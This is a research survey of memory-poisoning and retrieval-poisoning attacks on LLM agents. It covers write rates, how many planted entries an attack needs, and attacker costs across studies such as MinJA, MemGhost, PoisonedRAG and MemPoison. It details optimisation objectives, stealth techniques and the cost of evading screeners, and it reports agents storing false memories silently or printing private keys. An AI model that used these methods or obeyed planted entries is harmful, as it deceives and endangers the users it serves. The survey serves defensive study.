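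In unrelated tasks, the models acted on a retrieved entry in 0% to 6% of conversations and 6% to 17% of agent tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues think the entries work best when they resemble useful context, such as a preference or a workflow requirement, because the model can then follow them and still appear to do what the user asked. Their introduction describes the agents' 60–89% as a retrieval rate, but in the results it is how often the agents acted on an entry once they had retrieved it.

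They also ran the whole attack chain without replacing any entries, using a language model to select the relevant memories. In related tasks, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of agent tasks, depending on the model. The 3.0% figure is almost certainly Claude's, given how few harmful rules it stored. In unrelated tasks, the success rate did not exceed 5% for any model.

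### Memory files in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can keep instructions and notes in memory files that the user can open and edit. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside content rarely makes these agents overwrite such files. The evidence is thin, since the paper gives no write rate and mentions only in a footnote that some early attempts "do not trivially succeed". The failures are still notable because the instructions in the test workspace told the agent to record anything useful without asking permission.

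Their main experiments skip the writing step and begin with the attack text already in the files. This could happen if a user copied a ready-made configuration from an online forum. The workspace belonged to a fictional software engineer, and Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules in it:

- A file that the agent loads automatically told it to put code in every new Python file that prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.
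- A preferences file, which the agent reads if it chooses to, told it to install an old software package with known security flaws.
- A file of general behaviour rules told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money.

The first figure in each cell below is the share of single sessions in which the agent followed the rule. The second is how often the rule was still in memory after a separate run of three sessions. Each figure comes from ten trials.

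| Model | Prints the private key | Installs the flawed package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10% / 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 40% / 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% / 20% | 80% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

With only ten trials, an attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail every time in about one of every 18 such tests. The columns also differ in both the goal and the file, so comparing them can't show whether automatic loading made an attack stronger.

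Models that disobeyed a planted rule did not always remove it. Opus 4.7 never printed the key, but it also never removed the rule about it. When it identified the credit-card rule as an attack, it told the user and offered to delete the lines, but did not delete them itself. This is reasonable with somebody else's files, but it leaves the rule in place for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Both GPT models usually deleted the rule about the key and wrote a security rule in its place.

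GPT-5.2 scored zero for the flawed package because it didn't run the installation, but it accepted the instruction as legitimate, so the score is not a sign of caution. In one case it copied the requirement into the file that loads automatically, which strengthened the attacker's position.

Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones when the researchers repeated the attack in the same workspace. According to Gadgil and colleagues, the first session left the malicious code in the project, and the model was less likely to treat the code as suspicious when an existing file already contained it. Removing the rule from memory after the first session would therefore have left the malicious code in place.

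Claude Code stored rules from outside content much more readily in other experiments. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenClaw with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agents stored between 75% and 92% of the rules they found in imported material. However, the user explicitly asked the agent to adopt the imported conventions, and the agent received a second prompt if it didn't store the rule the first time.

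Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, using a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and a single exposure. The user asked Claude Code to rank some products, and a seller's image on the web page contained a request to remember to put the weakest one first in future. The agent stored the rule in 52.5% of cases when the request was in the image and 60.0% when it was ordinary text. In a new session without the page, it put that product first in 40.0% of cases after the image and 42.5% after the text, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. Getting an agent to add a note may be easier than getting it to rewrite the instruction files that its user maintains.

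### MemGhost: one email

Another possible reason for the failed attempts is that simple attacks don't work on these agents but optimised ones do. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Five handwritten attacks asked the agent to save a false memory silently, and neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored anything. The researchers then trained a language model to write the attack emails, a method they call MemGhost, and the same two models stored most of the false memories.

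MemGhost sends one email, with no chance to revise it after seeing how the agent reacts. To count as a full success, the agent must store the false memory, give no sign of it in its reply and act on it in a later session. Since the attacker can't practise on the victim, the training takes place on a replica agent with similar memory files and email tools. Another model judges each attempt, and the reward can be written as

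$$R=\mu\,q\,(s+\lambda)$$

Here *q* measures how well the stored entry keeps the intended meaning and passes for a genuine note, and *s* measures how little the reply reveals, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor *μ* is 1 if the entry goes into a file that loads in every session and 0.2 if the agent would have to retrieve it. The reward is zero if the agent stores nothing. The small constant *λ* keeps the reward above zero when the agent stores the memory but announces it, so that partial successes still contribute to training.

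The factor *μ* makes the training favour places where the entry does not have to be ranked in a search. An entry with a quality score of 0.9 and a completely discreet reply receives a reward of about 0.9 in a file that always loads, but only 0.18 in a daily log. This strategy tries to avoid ranking, rather than tuning the text to rank highly.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the email-writing model on successful emails they had found by search. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on replicas with different models and prompts, where it tried many emails and learned from the rewards. The finished model can write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

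The benchmark, WhisperBench, puts each attack email in an inbox with harmless ones on a real mail server. Of its 108 cases, 52 were used for training and 56 for testing. The false memories could cause harm to health, financial loss, misinformation, security breaches or disrupted work. The agent checked the inbox either on a schedule without the user present (background mode) or when the user asked it to (foreground mode).

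| Model | Background, stored | Background, full success | Foreground, stored | Foreground, full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |

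The full-success rates would be lower for an arbitrary false memory, because Zhang and colleagues used only entries that had already been shown to change the agent's behaviour. They put each of 200 candidates directly into OpenClaw's memory with GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that had an effect. The write rates are better evidence of what an email can do, because this selection tested whether a stored entry changes behaviour, not whether an email can get it stored.

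Stealth accounts for most of the gap between the two modes. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory in foreground mode, but it often printed its reasoning in the reply, where the user could see it. Models with more disciplined output gave short answers that hid the attack. When the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done, full success with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so asking exposes most attacks but doesn't prevent them, and the user would still have to delete the entry.

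### Why write rates differ

Write rates in these studies range from almost zero to almost 100%, and much of the difference comes from what the memory writer keeps. Some systems, such as MINJA's hospital agent and MemoryOS, store whole episodes, so any instruction in the episode also enters memory. Other writers reduce a session to short facts, and an instruction with a precise trigger and several conditions may not survive. In MemoryDojo, Mem0, a fact extractor, had the lowest write rates. A false statement about the user is more likely to be saved because it resembles the facts these writers are meant to extract.

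Whether an entry is planted also depends on what the component that writes to memory has access to. The separate extractor in the sleeper study never received the document, so it had nothing to save when the assistant read the attack and then gave an ordinary summary. All six models had lower write rates with the extractor than with their own save tool, and GPT-5.5's rate for harmful rules fell by half.

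The MemGhost results suggest that keeping the document from the component that writes memories protects more than the storage format does. Zhang and colleagues switched off the memory files of OpenClaw and Hermes and connected both agents to Mem0's database. With GPT-5.4 in background mode, the attack's full success rate was still 85.7% on both agents. In this set-up, the agent that read the email also used the memory tools, so the false memory didn't have to appear in a reply to the user first.

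Even with a separate extractor, the write rate depends heavily on which model does the extraction. Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations, based on 70 documents, through five extractor models. Averaged over the six assistants, the write rate was 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their main results use Flash-Lite, which had the highest rate for five of the six assistants, so an operator using another extractor might see far fewer planted entries.

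Agents are also more likely to store the attacker's text if it fits the task. In paired tests with GPT-5, Wang and colleagues changed only how well the promoted product matched the category the user had asked about. OpenClaw stored the attacker's rule in 60% of cases when the product was a good match and 30% when it was a poor one. For Claude Code the figures were 50% and 25%. In another test, a field that marked the rule as applying to a different record lowered Claude Code's write rate by 20 percentage points. Fitting the task is easier for an attacker who runs a shopping page and has a good idea of why an agent would visit it than for one who sends an email and can only guess what the agent will be working on.

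## How many planted entries are needed

One planted entry can be enough to change what an agent does. In published attacks, the number ranges from one to several dozen, in stores holding from about 25 to 21 million genuine entries. The numbers are hard to compare because some researchers count entries per question, others per victim and others for the whole store. The earliest counts come from fixed document collections, which have no memory writer.

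### From five texts per question to one

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five texts for each question they wanted a system to answer wrongly. Each text began with the question itself, so that it would closely match the question in a search, followed by a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that presented the false answer as fact. The collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the search returned the top five.

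Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. The lowest rate among the eight models tested was 88%. These figures are slightly too high because any reply containing the false answer counted as a success, even one that placed it "in an alternate universe". When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

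They also fixed the number of planted texts among the five that PaLM 2 received:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text produced the false answer about half the time, even alongside four genuine ones. Each additional planted text added much less than the first.

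*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question. The text repeats the question, then states that many outdated sources give the correct answer and that the latest data confirm the false one. Because this discredits the genuine texts, the planted text doesn't have to outnumber them. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 69% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text. The search returned the planted text at least 98% of the time in both cases, so the difference comes from the wording. When the researchers gave the system additional correct knowledge as a defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only to 80%.

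Both attacks need at least one planted text per question, so corrupting a hundred answers takes a hundred texts or more. The attacker must also know roughly what users will ask, but not the exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

Agents may be harder to mislead than systems that search once and then answer, likely because an agent writes its own search terms, which match the planted texts less closely than the original question does. Zou and colleagues ran a small test on an agent that chose its own searches, although *Architecture Matters* (2026) describes the tests of both attacks as limited to systems that search once. In that small test, five planted texts per question succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three datasets.

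AgentPoison (Chen et al.) reports a poison rate below 0.1% instead of a count of planted entries. The tested agents' stores held between 700 and 23,000 entries. A rate of 0.1% would be 23 entries in the largest store and less than one in the smallest, so the reported rate cannot apply to every agent tested.

### MINJA's true count

MINJA seems to need 10 or 15 planted entries, one for each attack question, but it may leave several times as many in the store. The attacker shortens each question in steps, and the agent answers every version. Dong and colleagues' procedure includes the saving step in this loop, so every version that draws out the malicious reasoning leaves its own entry. They also write that shortening puts more malicious records into the store, and they reproduce saved records for both the full prompt and the bare question.

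The researchers shortened the prompt four times for patients and five times for drugs, products and exam terms, so each question had five or six versions, including the full prompt. For one pair of patients, 15 questions could leave 75 planted entries beside 54 genuine ones, so 58% of the store would be planted. With only 15 planted entries, the share would be 22%. For the agent that takes exams, ten questions could leave 60 planted entries beside 30 genuine ones, or 67% of the store.

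These are upper limits, because some versions may fail to produce the malicious reasoning. The reported write rate doesn't show how many fail, since it is calculated per attack question, not per stored record. Many of the extra entries probably never reach the model, because the longer versions match a victim's question less closely.

However, planted entries were also retrieved for questions the attacker had not targeted. The exam agent retrieves five entries per question, and when the question did not contain the victim term, an average of only 3.2 were harmless. Planted entries therefore made up about 36% of those retrieved, which may explain why accuracy on these questions fell by ten points.

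### MemoryGraft: ten harmful records among 110

MINJA works only on questions that contain the victim term. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tried to change how an agent handles ordinary requests that contain no trigger or victim term. The attack targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. DataInterpreter saves its successful tasks and imitates them later.

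The attacker gives the agent a document, such as a README file, that includes code. The agent runs the code, which builds a memory store of 110 records. One hundred describe sound ways to clean, model and report data. The other ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, and are labelled "validated" and "safe".

The agent searches this store once with BM25, a standard formula that ranks records by the words they share with the request, and once by comparing embeddings. It combines the top three records from each search, so it receives between three and six different records per request. Over 12 test requests it received 48 records, of which 23 were harmful, a context share of 47.9%. Harmful records made up only 9.1% of the store, so 48 records drawn at random would have included about four harmful ones.

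This result measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the planted records led the agent to adopt unsafe shortcuts, but they report no test of what it did after retrieving them, and they list their focus on retrieval statistics as a limitation. The number of requests that retrieved harmful records is also uncertain, because they give only the total for all 12 requests. The 23 harmful records could have come from as few as four requests, with up to six each, or from all 12.

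The test also favoured the attacker. Srivastava and He wrote both the harmful records and the test requests, and the two cover many of the same topics, including schema checks and anonymisation. The 100 harmless records also came from the attacker's document, so all 110 records were planted and the harmful ones were not ranked against a history of the agent's own work.

### MemPoison: one entry that survives the memory writer

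MemoryGraft avoids the memory writer by having the agent run code that builds the memory store. The attack in *MemPoison* pairs a trigger phrase with a harmful claim, as AgentPoison does, but has to get past a writer that extracts and rewords what it keeps.

A selective writer can break this pairing in three ways. It may drop the trigger as meaningless, save the trigger and the claim as separate entries, or reword the trigger so that it no longer matches. To prevent the first two, the attacker uses GPT-4 to write a sentence in which the claim depends on the trigger, so that the writer is likely to keep them together as a single fact. To prevent rewording, the attacker makes the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly. The search for a trigger τ uses the loss

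$$L_{\text{ent}}(\tau)=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t\in\tau}\log p\big(y_t=c\mid T(\tau,s_i)\big)$$

Here T(τ, s_i) is a sentence that joins the trigger τ to the *i*-th of B sample texts, and |τ| is its number of tokens. For each token *t*, *p* is the probability that a name-recognition model labels it as the chosen type of name, *c*. The loss is low when the model recognises every token as part of a name in every sentence.

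The attacker uses this loss to shortlist replacement tokens, then keeps the one that best gathers texts containing the trigger into a tight cluster far from ordinary texts. AgentPoison's compactness and uniqueness losses serve the same two purposes.

The main test covered three memory systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) and three agents (personal, medical and financial). Each store held 2,000 genuine entries and one planted entry. When the query contained the trigger, the attack succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time. Versions of AgentPoison and MINJA adapted to the same systems never exceeded a 31% success rate. The comparison may be unfair to MINJA because it relies on planting many similar records, and the default here was a single entry.

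Without the joining sentence, Mem0 stored the same trigger and claim about half the time, but the search never ranked the stored entry first. When the researchers planted the harmful claim with no trigger, the memory systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but it never ranked first either. A single entry was enough only because the attacker had matched it to the later query.

Getting that one entry stored can still be difficult. In a test on the Hermes agent, where the same model answers users and decides what to remember, GPT-5.4 stored the entry in 83% of attempts and the attack succeeded 71% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 20% and 12%. But when Mem0 managed the memory and Claude only answered questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

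Additional planted entries brought little benefit. With 8,000 genuine entries in the store, a single planted entry ranked first for most triggered queries, and with two or more, a planted entry ranked first for all of them. AgentPoison and MINJA needed more entries to reach comparable rates. The extra entries also made MINJA easier to notice, because the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 50% with one planted entry to below 20% with four.

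### Why success can peak when k equals the number planted

In another test, the researchers planted five entries and varied k. MemPoison succeeded every time at every value of k they tested. The weaker attacks used for comparison, including one with a random trigger, did best when k was about five.

Suppose first that all *n* planted entries rank above every genuine one. A search for the top k entries then returns min(k, *n*) planted entries, which make up min(1, *n*/k) of the context. If five entries are planted, a search with k = 3 returns three planted entries and no genuine ones. At k = 5 it returns all five planted entries and still no genuine ones, so this is the only value of k that maximises both the number and the share of planted entries. At larger k the search still returns all five, but genuine entries fill half of the context at k = 10 and three quarters at k = 20.

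Weaker attacks do badly at small k partly because some of their entries rank below genuine ones, so a short list may contain few or none of them. Raising k at first retrieves more planted entries, but once the search has returned them all, a larger k can only add genuine ones, which give the model other material to rely on. PoisonedRAG shows the same decline in attack success once k exceeds five, the number of texts planted per question.

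MemPoison's results show that the decline is not inevitable. CorruptRAG also succeeded about as often with k = 30 as with k = 5, although at k = 30 its single text was only a thirtieth of what the model received. Extra genuine entries probably help only if they give the model a reason to reject the planted one. CorruptRAG's text describes such entries as outdated, and a genuine memory may be unrelated to MemPoison's claim.

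### MemVenom and web agents

Some web agents remember screenshots as well as text and search their memory with an image of the current page. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked agents of this kind whose memory is a graph of linked entries (nodes). The attacker inserts a small group of linked nodes directly into the store before it is put to use. One node contains a screenshot with an optimised visual trigger, another states the attacker's goal, and a third holds an image designed to make the model put its memories ahead of the user's request. If the trigger appears on a page, the search returns the first node, and the links bring in the others.

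According to the paper, "only a few" nodes carrying the trigger screenshot were enough for reliable retrieval. Nodes inserted without optimisation were almost never retrieved. Retrieval of the planted nodes stayed high as k varied when the trigger was on the page, but was rare without it.

The links complicate counting entries, because only one node has to rank high enough for the search to return it. When the researchers removed that node in a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, the search never returned the other two. When they removed the third node instead, retrieval remained at 98%, but overall success fell from 94% to 75%.

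The full test covered three web agents, four models and four kinds of harmful goal. The agents retrieved planted nodes more than 90% of the time in 47 of the 48 combinations. How often they then acted on them varied far more. With GPT-5.4, overall success ranged from 23% to 99%. Some of these figures are probably based on very few tasks, since GPT-5.4's two lowest action rates, 29.41% and 35.29%, match 5/17 and 6/17.

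### Store share and the competition for slots

The table below compares the studies that give exact counts. A "slot" is one place in the list of entries that the search returns.

| Attack and test | Model | Planted entries | Genuine entries | k | Retrieval | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | PaLM 2 | 5 per question | 2.7 million | 5 | 96% of slots | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, same questions, Wikipedia | PaLM 2 | 5 per question | 21 million | 5 | 95% of slots | 95% |
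| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 1 per question | 2.7 million | 5 | 98% of questions | 97% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 15 questions, up to 75 records | 54 | 4 | not separate | 57.0% |
| MINJA, Webshop | GPT-4o | 15 questions, up to 90 records | 50 | 3 | not separate | 98.9% |
| MemoryGraft | GPT-4o | 10 | 100 | 3 per search | 47.9% of slots | not measured |
| MemPoison, personal agent, Mem0 | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 2,000 | 1 for retrieval | 98% of triggered queries | 95% of triggered queries |

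The share of the store that is planted is a poor predictor of how often an attack succeeds. The five texts planted for each PoisonedRAG question made up about 0.00002% of the Wikipedia collection, yet the attack succeeded 95% of the time. MINJA's records made up at least a fifth of the MIMIC-III agent's store, but that attack succeeded only 57% of the time.

The number of planted entries that compete for a given query matters more. Let *n* be the number of planted entries written for that kind of query, and *g* the number of genuine entries that score higher than they do. If the planted entries all have similar scores, the number retrieved is

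$$r=\min\big(n,\ \max(0,\ k-g)\big)$$

When the search returns the five highest-scoring entries (k = 5) and the store contains five planted ones, it returns all five planted entries if no genuine entry scores higher, two if three do, and none if five do. A larger store protects the user only if some of the additional entries outrank the planted ones.

A comparison within MINJA supports this account. Dong and colleagues kept the number of attack questions the same and increased the number of harmless queries from other users, averaging the results over three pairs of victim and target for each dataset:

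| Harmless queries added | MIMIC-III, GPT-4 | eICU, GPT-4 | Webshop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Store share fell by a similar amount in all three settings, but success collapsed only on MIMIC-III. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients in MIMIC-III are short and worded alike, so a harmless record about one patient can compete for a slot when someone asks about another. On Webshop, a record about a different product competes less. Part of the drop in success on MIMIC-III came from the write rate, which also fell, from 100% to 82.2%.

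Increasing the collection from 2.7 million texts to 21 million made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG's success, while adding 75 harmless queries cut MINJA's success on MIMIC-III by more than half. Genuine entries that compete directly with the planted ones can have an even larger effect. In the test by Sunil and colleagues, six genuine records about the victim almost stopped the attack.

The formula covers only retrieval, but the effect also depends on how the model uses the entries it receives. PoisonedRAG's results for one to five planted texts isolate that step, because the researchers chose the mix of planted and other texts themselves. The results suggest that getting one planted text into the retrieved set often matters more than filling the remaining slots. However, they come from factual questions and older models. It may take more to change an agent's decision about whether to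 send money or delete a file, and MemVenom's widely varying action rates suggest that the effect depends on both the goal and the agent.

### When one entry has to cover a broad topic

Most of the attacks that succeed with one entry have a narrow target. CorruptRAG's text repeats a particular question, and MemPoison's entry depends on a particular trigger. A user who asks about health in many different ways is harder to target, because *g* changes with every question. A general entry about health may be the best match for an unusual complaint, but if the store already has several notes about migraines, they will outrank it when the user asks about migraines.

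InjecMEM's single entry has this difficulty, and it was retrieved for only about a third of the first fifty questions on its topic. One entry can be retrieved for more queries when it has little competition. In MemoryDojo, where the store started empty, a single unoptimised payload was retrieved for more than half of later queries.

An attacker can cover a broad topic by planting more entries, each aimed at a different kind of request. This is why MINJA varies its attack questions and why each of MemoryGraft's ten shortcuts answers a different data-analysis request. The total then depends on how many kinds of request the topic contains. If an attacker needs two entries to win a slot for one kind of request, and the topic has 20 kinds with no overlap, the attacker needs 40 entries. That is still a tiny fraction of a large store, but each added entry gives the operator another chance to notice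 the attack.

The wording of an entry can reduce the number an attacker needs. The basic CorruptRAG text changes the answer to one question but may fail on a related question that relies on the same fact. In a second version of the attack, a language model rewrites the text as general knowledge so that the false answer carries over to related questions. A trigger reduces the number further because one entry can affect every request that contains the trigger. The attacker then has to get the trigger into the victim's request, for example by hiding it in a web page or document that the user asks the agent to summarise.

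Store size can still matter when a store covers a single subject. If a hospital agent's store holds only patient records, most new entries resemble the ones an attacker would plant, so growth raises *g* for many queries, as it seems to have done on MIMIC-III. In a general assistant's store, thousands of notes about travel and recipes don't protect a question about invoices. An operator would learn more by running typical requests against the store and counting the genuine entries that closely match each one than by measuring the store's total size. A single planted entry is most likely to be retrieved for requests with fewer than k such matches.

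## What it costs to plant an entry

The number of planted entries is a poor guide to how hard an attack is to carry out. InjecMEM plants only one, but its attacker first has to run a search on a copy of the agent's language model. A MINJA attacker can plant up to 90 entries with only a login and enough time.

To plant an entry, an attacker may need access, knowledge and effort, and may risk being noticed by a person or a filter. Access means a way to get text into memory, such as write permission for the store, an account on an agent with a shared store, or a page that the agent will read. Knowledge covers the queries users are likely to make, the embedding model and the language model. Effort means queries, computing and money. An attack that reduces one of these four usually increases another.

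| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Effort | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write access to the store | The embedding model | Search for a trigger phrase | The trigger must appear in the victim's request |
| MINJA | An account on an agent with a shared store | The victim term and typical questions about it | 60 to 90 queries per victim-target pair | Many queries with an explicit false redirection |
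| InjecMEM | One message to the agent | The topic, the prompt layout and the model's parameters | Gradient search, length not stated | One message containing near-gibberish |
| MemoryDojo's optimised texts | One tool result that the agent reads | The memory system and the kind of task | Rounds of trial runs, number not stated | One tool result containing an instruction |
| MemGhost | One email | Roughly how the agent keeps its memory | Training an email-writing model on replica agents | One email |
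| Plain false sentences | Any channel the agent saves from | Likely questions | One generation pass, three entries per question | No instruction or odd wording to detect |
| Pre-filled links | A user's click | Which assistant the user has | A ready-made plugin | Anyone can read the request in the link |

The effort needed to gain access is hard to estimate because it depends on the victim. Anyone can send an email, but logging in to a hospital's agent requires a job there or a stolen account. Tian and colleagues describe another route for InjecMEM, in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the attack text. The attacker must also break into the tool, but the planted entry stays in memory after the owner repairs the tool.

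Knowing what users will ask helps an attacker with almost every way of planting an entry. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested false memories meant to change an assistant's answers, the search returned them for 90% to 95% of closely related queries and 3% to 8% of distant ones. An attacker who guesses the wrong subject loses about nine retrievals in ten. The subject may be easy to guess for an agent with an obvious purpose, such as a shopping assistant. MINJA requires the attacker to know something more specific. In its MIMIC-III test, the victim term is a patient's ID number, which an outsider would first have to find out.

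### MINJA's query budget

Dong and colleagues don't give a total number of queries, but it follows from their settings. If the attacker starts with *a* attack questions and shortens each one *s* times, sending every version once takes

$$N = a\,(s+1)$$

queries, where the 1 is for the full version.

| Dataset and victim term | Attack questions | Times shortened | Queries, full version included | Queries, shortened versions only |
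|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, patient | 15 | 4 | 75 | 60 |
| eICU, drug | 15 | 5 | 90 | 75 |
| Webshop, product | 15 | 5 | 90 | 75 |
| MMLU, exam term | 10 | 5 | 60 | 50 |

The last column follows the printed algorithm, which makes its first cut to the prompt before sending anything. But some of the saved records contain the full prompt, so 60 to 90 queries is the better estimate for one victim-target pair with no retries. An attacker who wanted to redirect ten patients' records would need about 750 queries.

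The attacker's direct costs are small, because the operator pays for the agent's computing. Typing 90 queries at one a minute would take an hour and a half. Shopping might be an exception, because the agent saves only successful purchases. In an example from the paper, the agent buys a $3.69 pack of floss picks. Ninety such orders from a real shop would cost about $330, unless the attacker could cancel them and the agent still kept the records.

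Being noticed is a bigger problem for the attacker. In these experiments, the attacker sent 60 to 90 queries, more than the 30 or 50 that all the other users sent together. Real agents have more traffic, but one account asking the same question six times in slightly different forms would still be unusual.

Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o screen the attack questions. One prompt, written to catch claims that one patient's data is stored under another's, flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping or exam agents. A general prompt asking about any potential risk flagged 53 of 135 attack questions on the shopping agent and 29 of 90 on the exam agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III. The researchers conclude that specific prompts don't generalise and that general ones raise too many false alarms.

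These rates are for single questions, though, and MINJA needs 10 or 15 of them. If the screener caught each shopping question independently with probability 53/135, all 15 would escape in only about one in 1,800 attacks. The attacker's true odds are better, because questions about the same pair share wording and a screener that misses one may miss them all. Even so, an operator who counts flags per account should do better than the single-question rates suggest, and the general prompt raised no false alarms on 50 harmless shopping questions. Dong and colleagues point out that several attackers could coordinate to get around a limit on queries per user. That would reduce each account's exposure, but the attackers would need access to several accounts.

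### What optimisation takes

InjecMEM needs only one message to the agent because the attacker searches for an effective command beforehand. If the search runs for *T* steps and tries *W* edited commands per step on *B* invented prompts, the model has to score about *T* × *W* × *B* prompts, in addition to computing gradients. Tian and colleagues used five invented prompts, drawn from a set whose prompts average about 1,000 words, but they don't state the number of steps, the number of edited commands, the GPU time or the money spent. In a hypothetical search with 250 steps, 512 commands per step and five prompts per batch, the model would score about 640,000 prompts.

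The attacker can reuse one search for many attacks. The invented prompts are unrelated to the target topic, so a finished command should work for health, finance or any other topic once the attacker writes a new anchor. The attacker needs a new search for a different target output and, in most cases, for a different model.

The count of one message also leaves out some preparation. To build realistic practice prompts, Tian and colleagues first had to learn how the memory system lays out the text it gives the model, so they told the agent to ignore its instructions and repeat its prompt. If the software is public, an attacker could do the same on a private copy. Against a closed product, the attacker would have to send at least one more message, which would be conspicuous.

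Yang and colleagues optimised the attack texts for MemoryDojo without using any model's parameters. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol the attacker's goal, a description of the memory system and a general outline of the tasks. In each round, Sol proposed revisions with a diagnosis of what was limiting the attack. After automatic checks, the best revision went into multi-session practice runs in a simulated environment whose tools and tasks differed from the benchmark's. Sol then received the results, including whether each failure occurred at writing, retrieval or action. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers kept the text with the highest later-task effect rate, provided the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks.

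This paper doesn't report the number of rounds or the cost either. The practice runs were probably the largest expense, because every session uses model calls for both the agent and its memory system. The researchers also optimised separately for each of the 20 combinations of memory system and kind of task.

The benefit of optimisation varied greatly between memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a store that started empty, optimisation raised the later-task effect rate from 15.3% to 46.3% on Letta, which always keeps some memory blocks in view, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% on Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph. The optimised texts also affected agents running on three other models, so an attacker may not need to know the exact model. Yang and colleagues give no results for unoptimised texts on those models, so how much optimisation helped there is unknown.

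Reinforcement learning can train a small model to write such entries, but a high retrieval rate may not change the agent's answers much. In a student project, a 3-billion-parameter model learned in 400 training steps to plant false facts, such as a wrong rent, in the memory of a finance assistant that ran on a 7-billion-parameter model. The search returned the planted fact among its top five results in 96.5% of 600 tests, compared with 14.4% for entries built from random choices. However, the assistant gave the false value in only 8.8% of tests. It usually kept to the true value, which it could often find in other memories or in account records. The students did not report computing time or financial cost.

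Whether optimisation is worth paying for depends on how many people the attacker can target. On Letta, the unoptimised text changed at least one later task in 16.7% of runs, and the optimised text did so in 50.5%. If an attacker emails the text at one cent per message and optimisation costs $300 (both prices are invented), affecting 100 users takes about 600 unoptimised emails, costing $6, or about 200 optimised ones, costing $302 including the optimisation. The unoptimised attack costs about a fiftieth as much, but it reaches 400 more people, any of whom might report the email. Optimisation makes more sense against a single valuable victim, because the attacker can't make up for a weak text by sending it to more people.

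### Plain false sentences

Writing an attack text without optimisation costs almost nothing. *ShadowMerge* (2026), which presents an attack on graph-based memory, is unusual in stating a price. At GPT-4o's rates of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, generating one attack text cost between $0.00023 and $0.00032, so a dollar would buy at least 3,000. The higher price covers at most 128 tokens, little more than a short request and a sentence or two in reply. It excludes retries, the victim's queries and the judging of results, and a working attack may need several texts.

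In *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a language model wrote the planted entries in a single pass, with no trigger, no instruction and no testing against the search. Each entry was a short, simple exchange in which a user asks a question and the assistant gives a wrong answer, such as 15 playlists instead of 20. Three entries per question gave the same false answer in different conversational settings. The 360 entries made up 1.2% of the store, which implies about 30,000 entries in total. They cut the agent's accuracy on a memory benchmark from 85% to 30%, and a screening system that checked every write rejected none of them.

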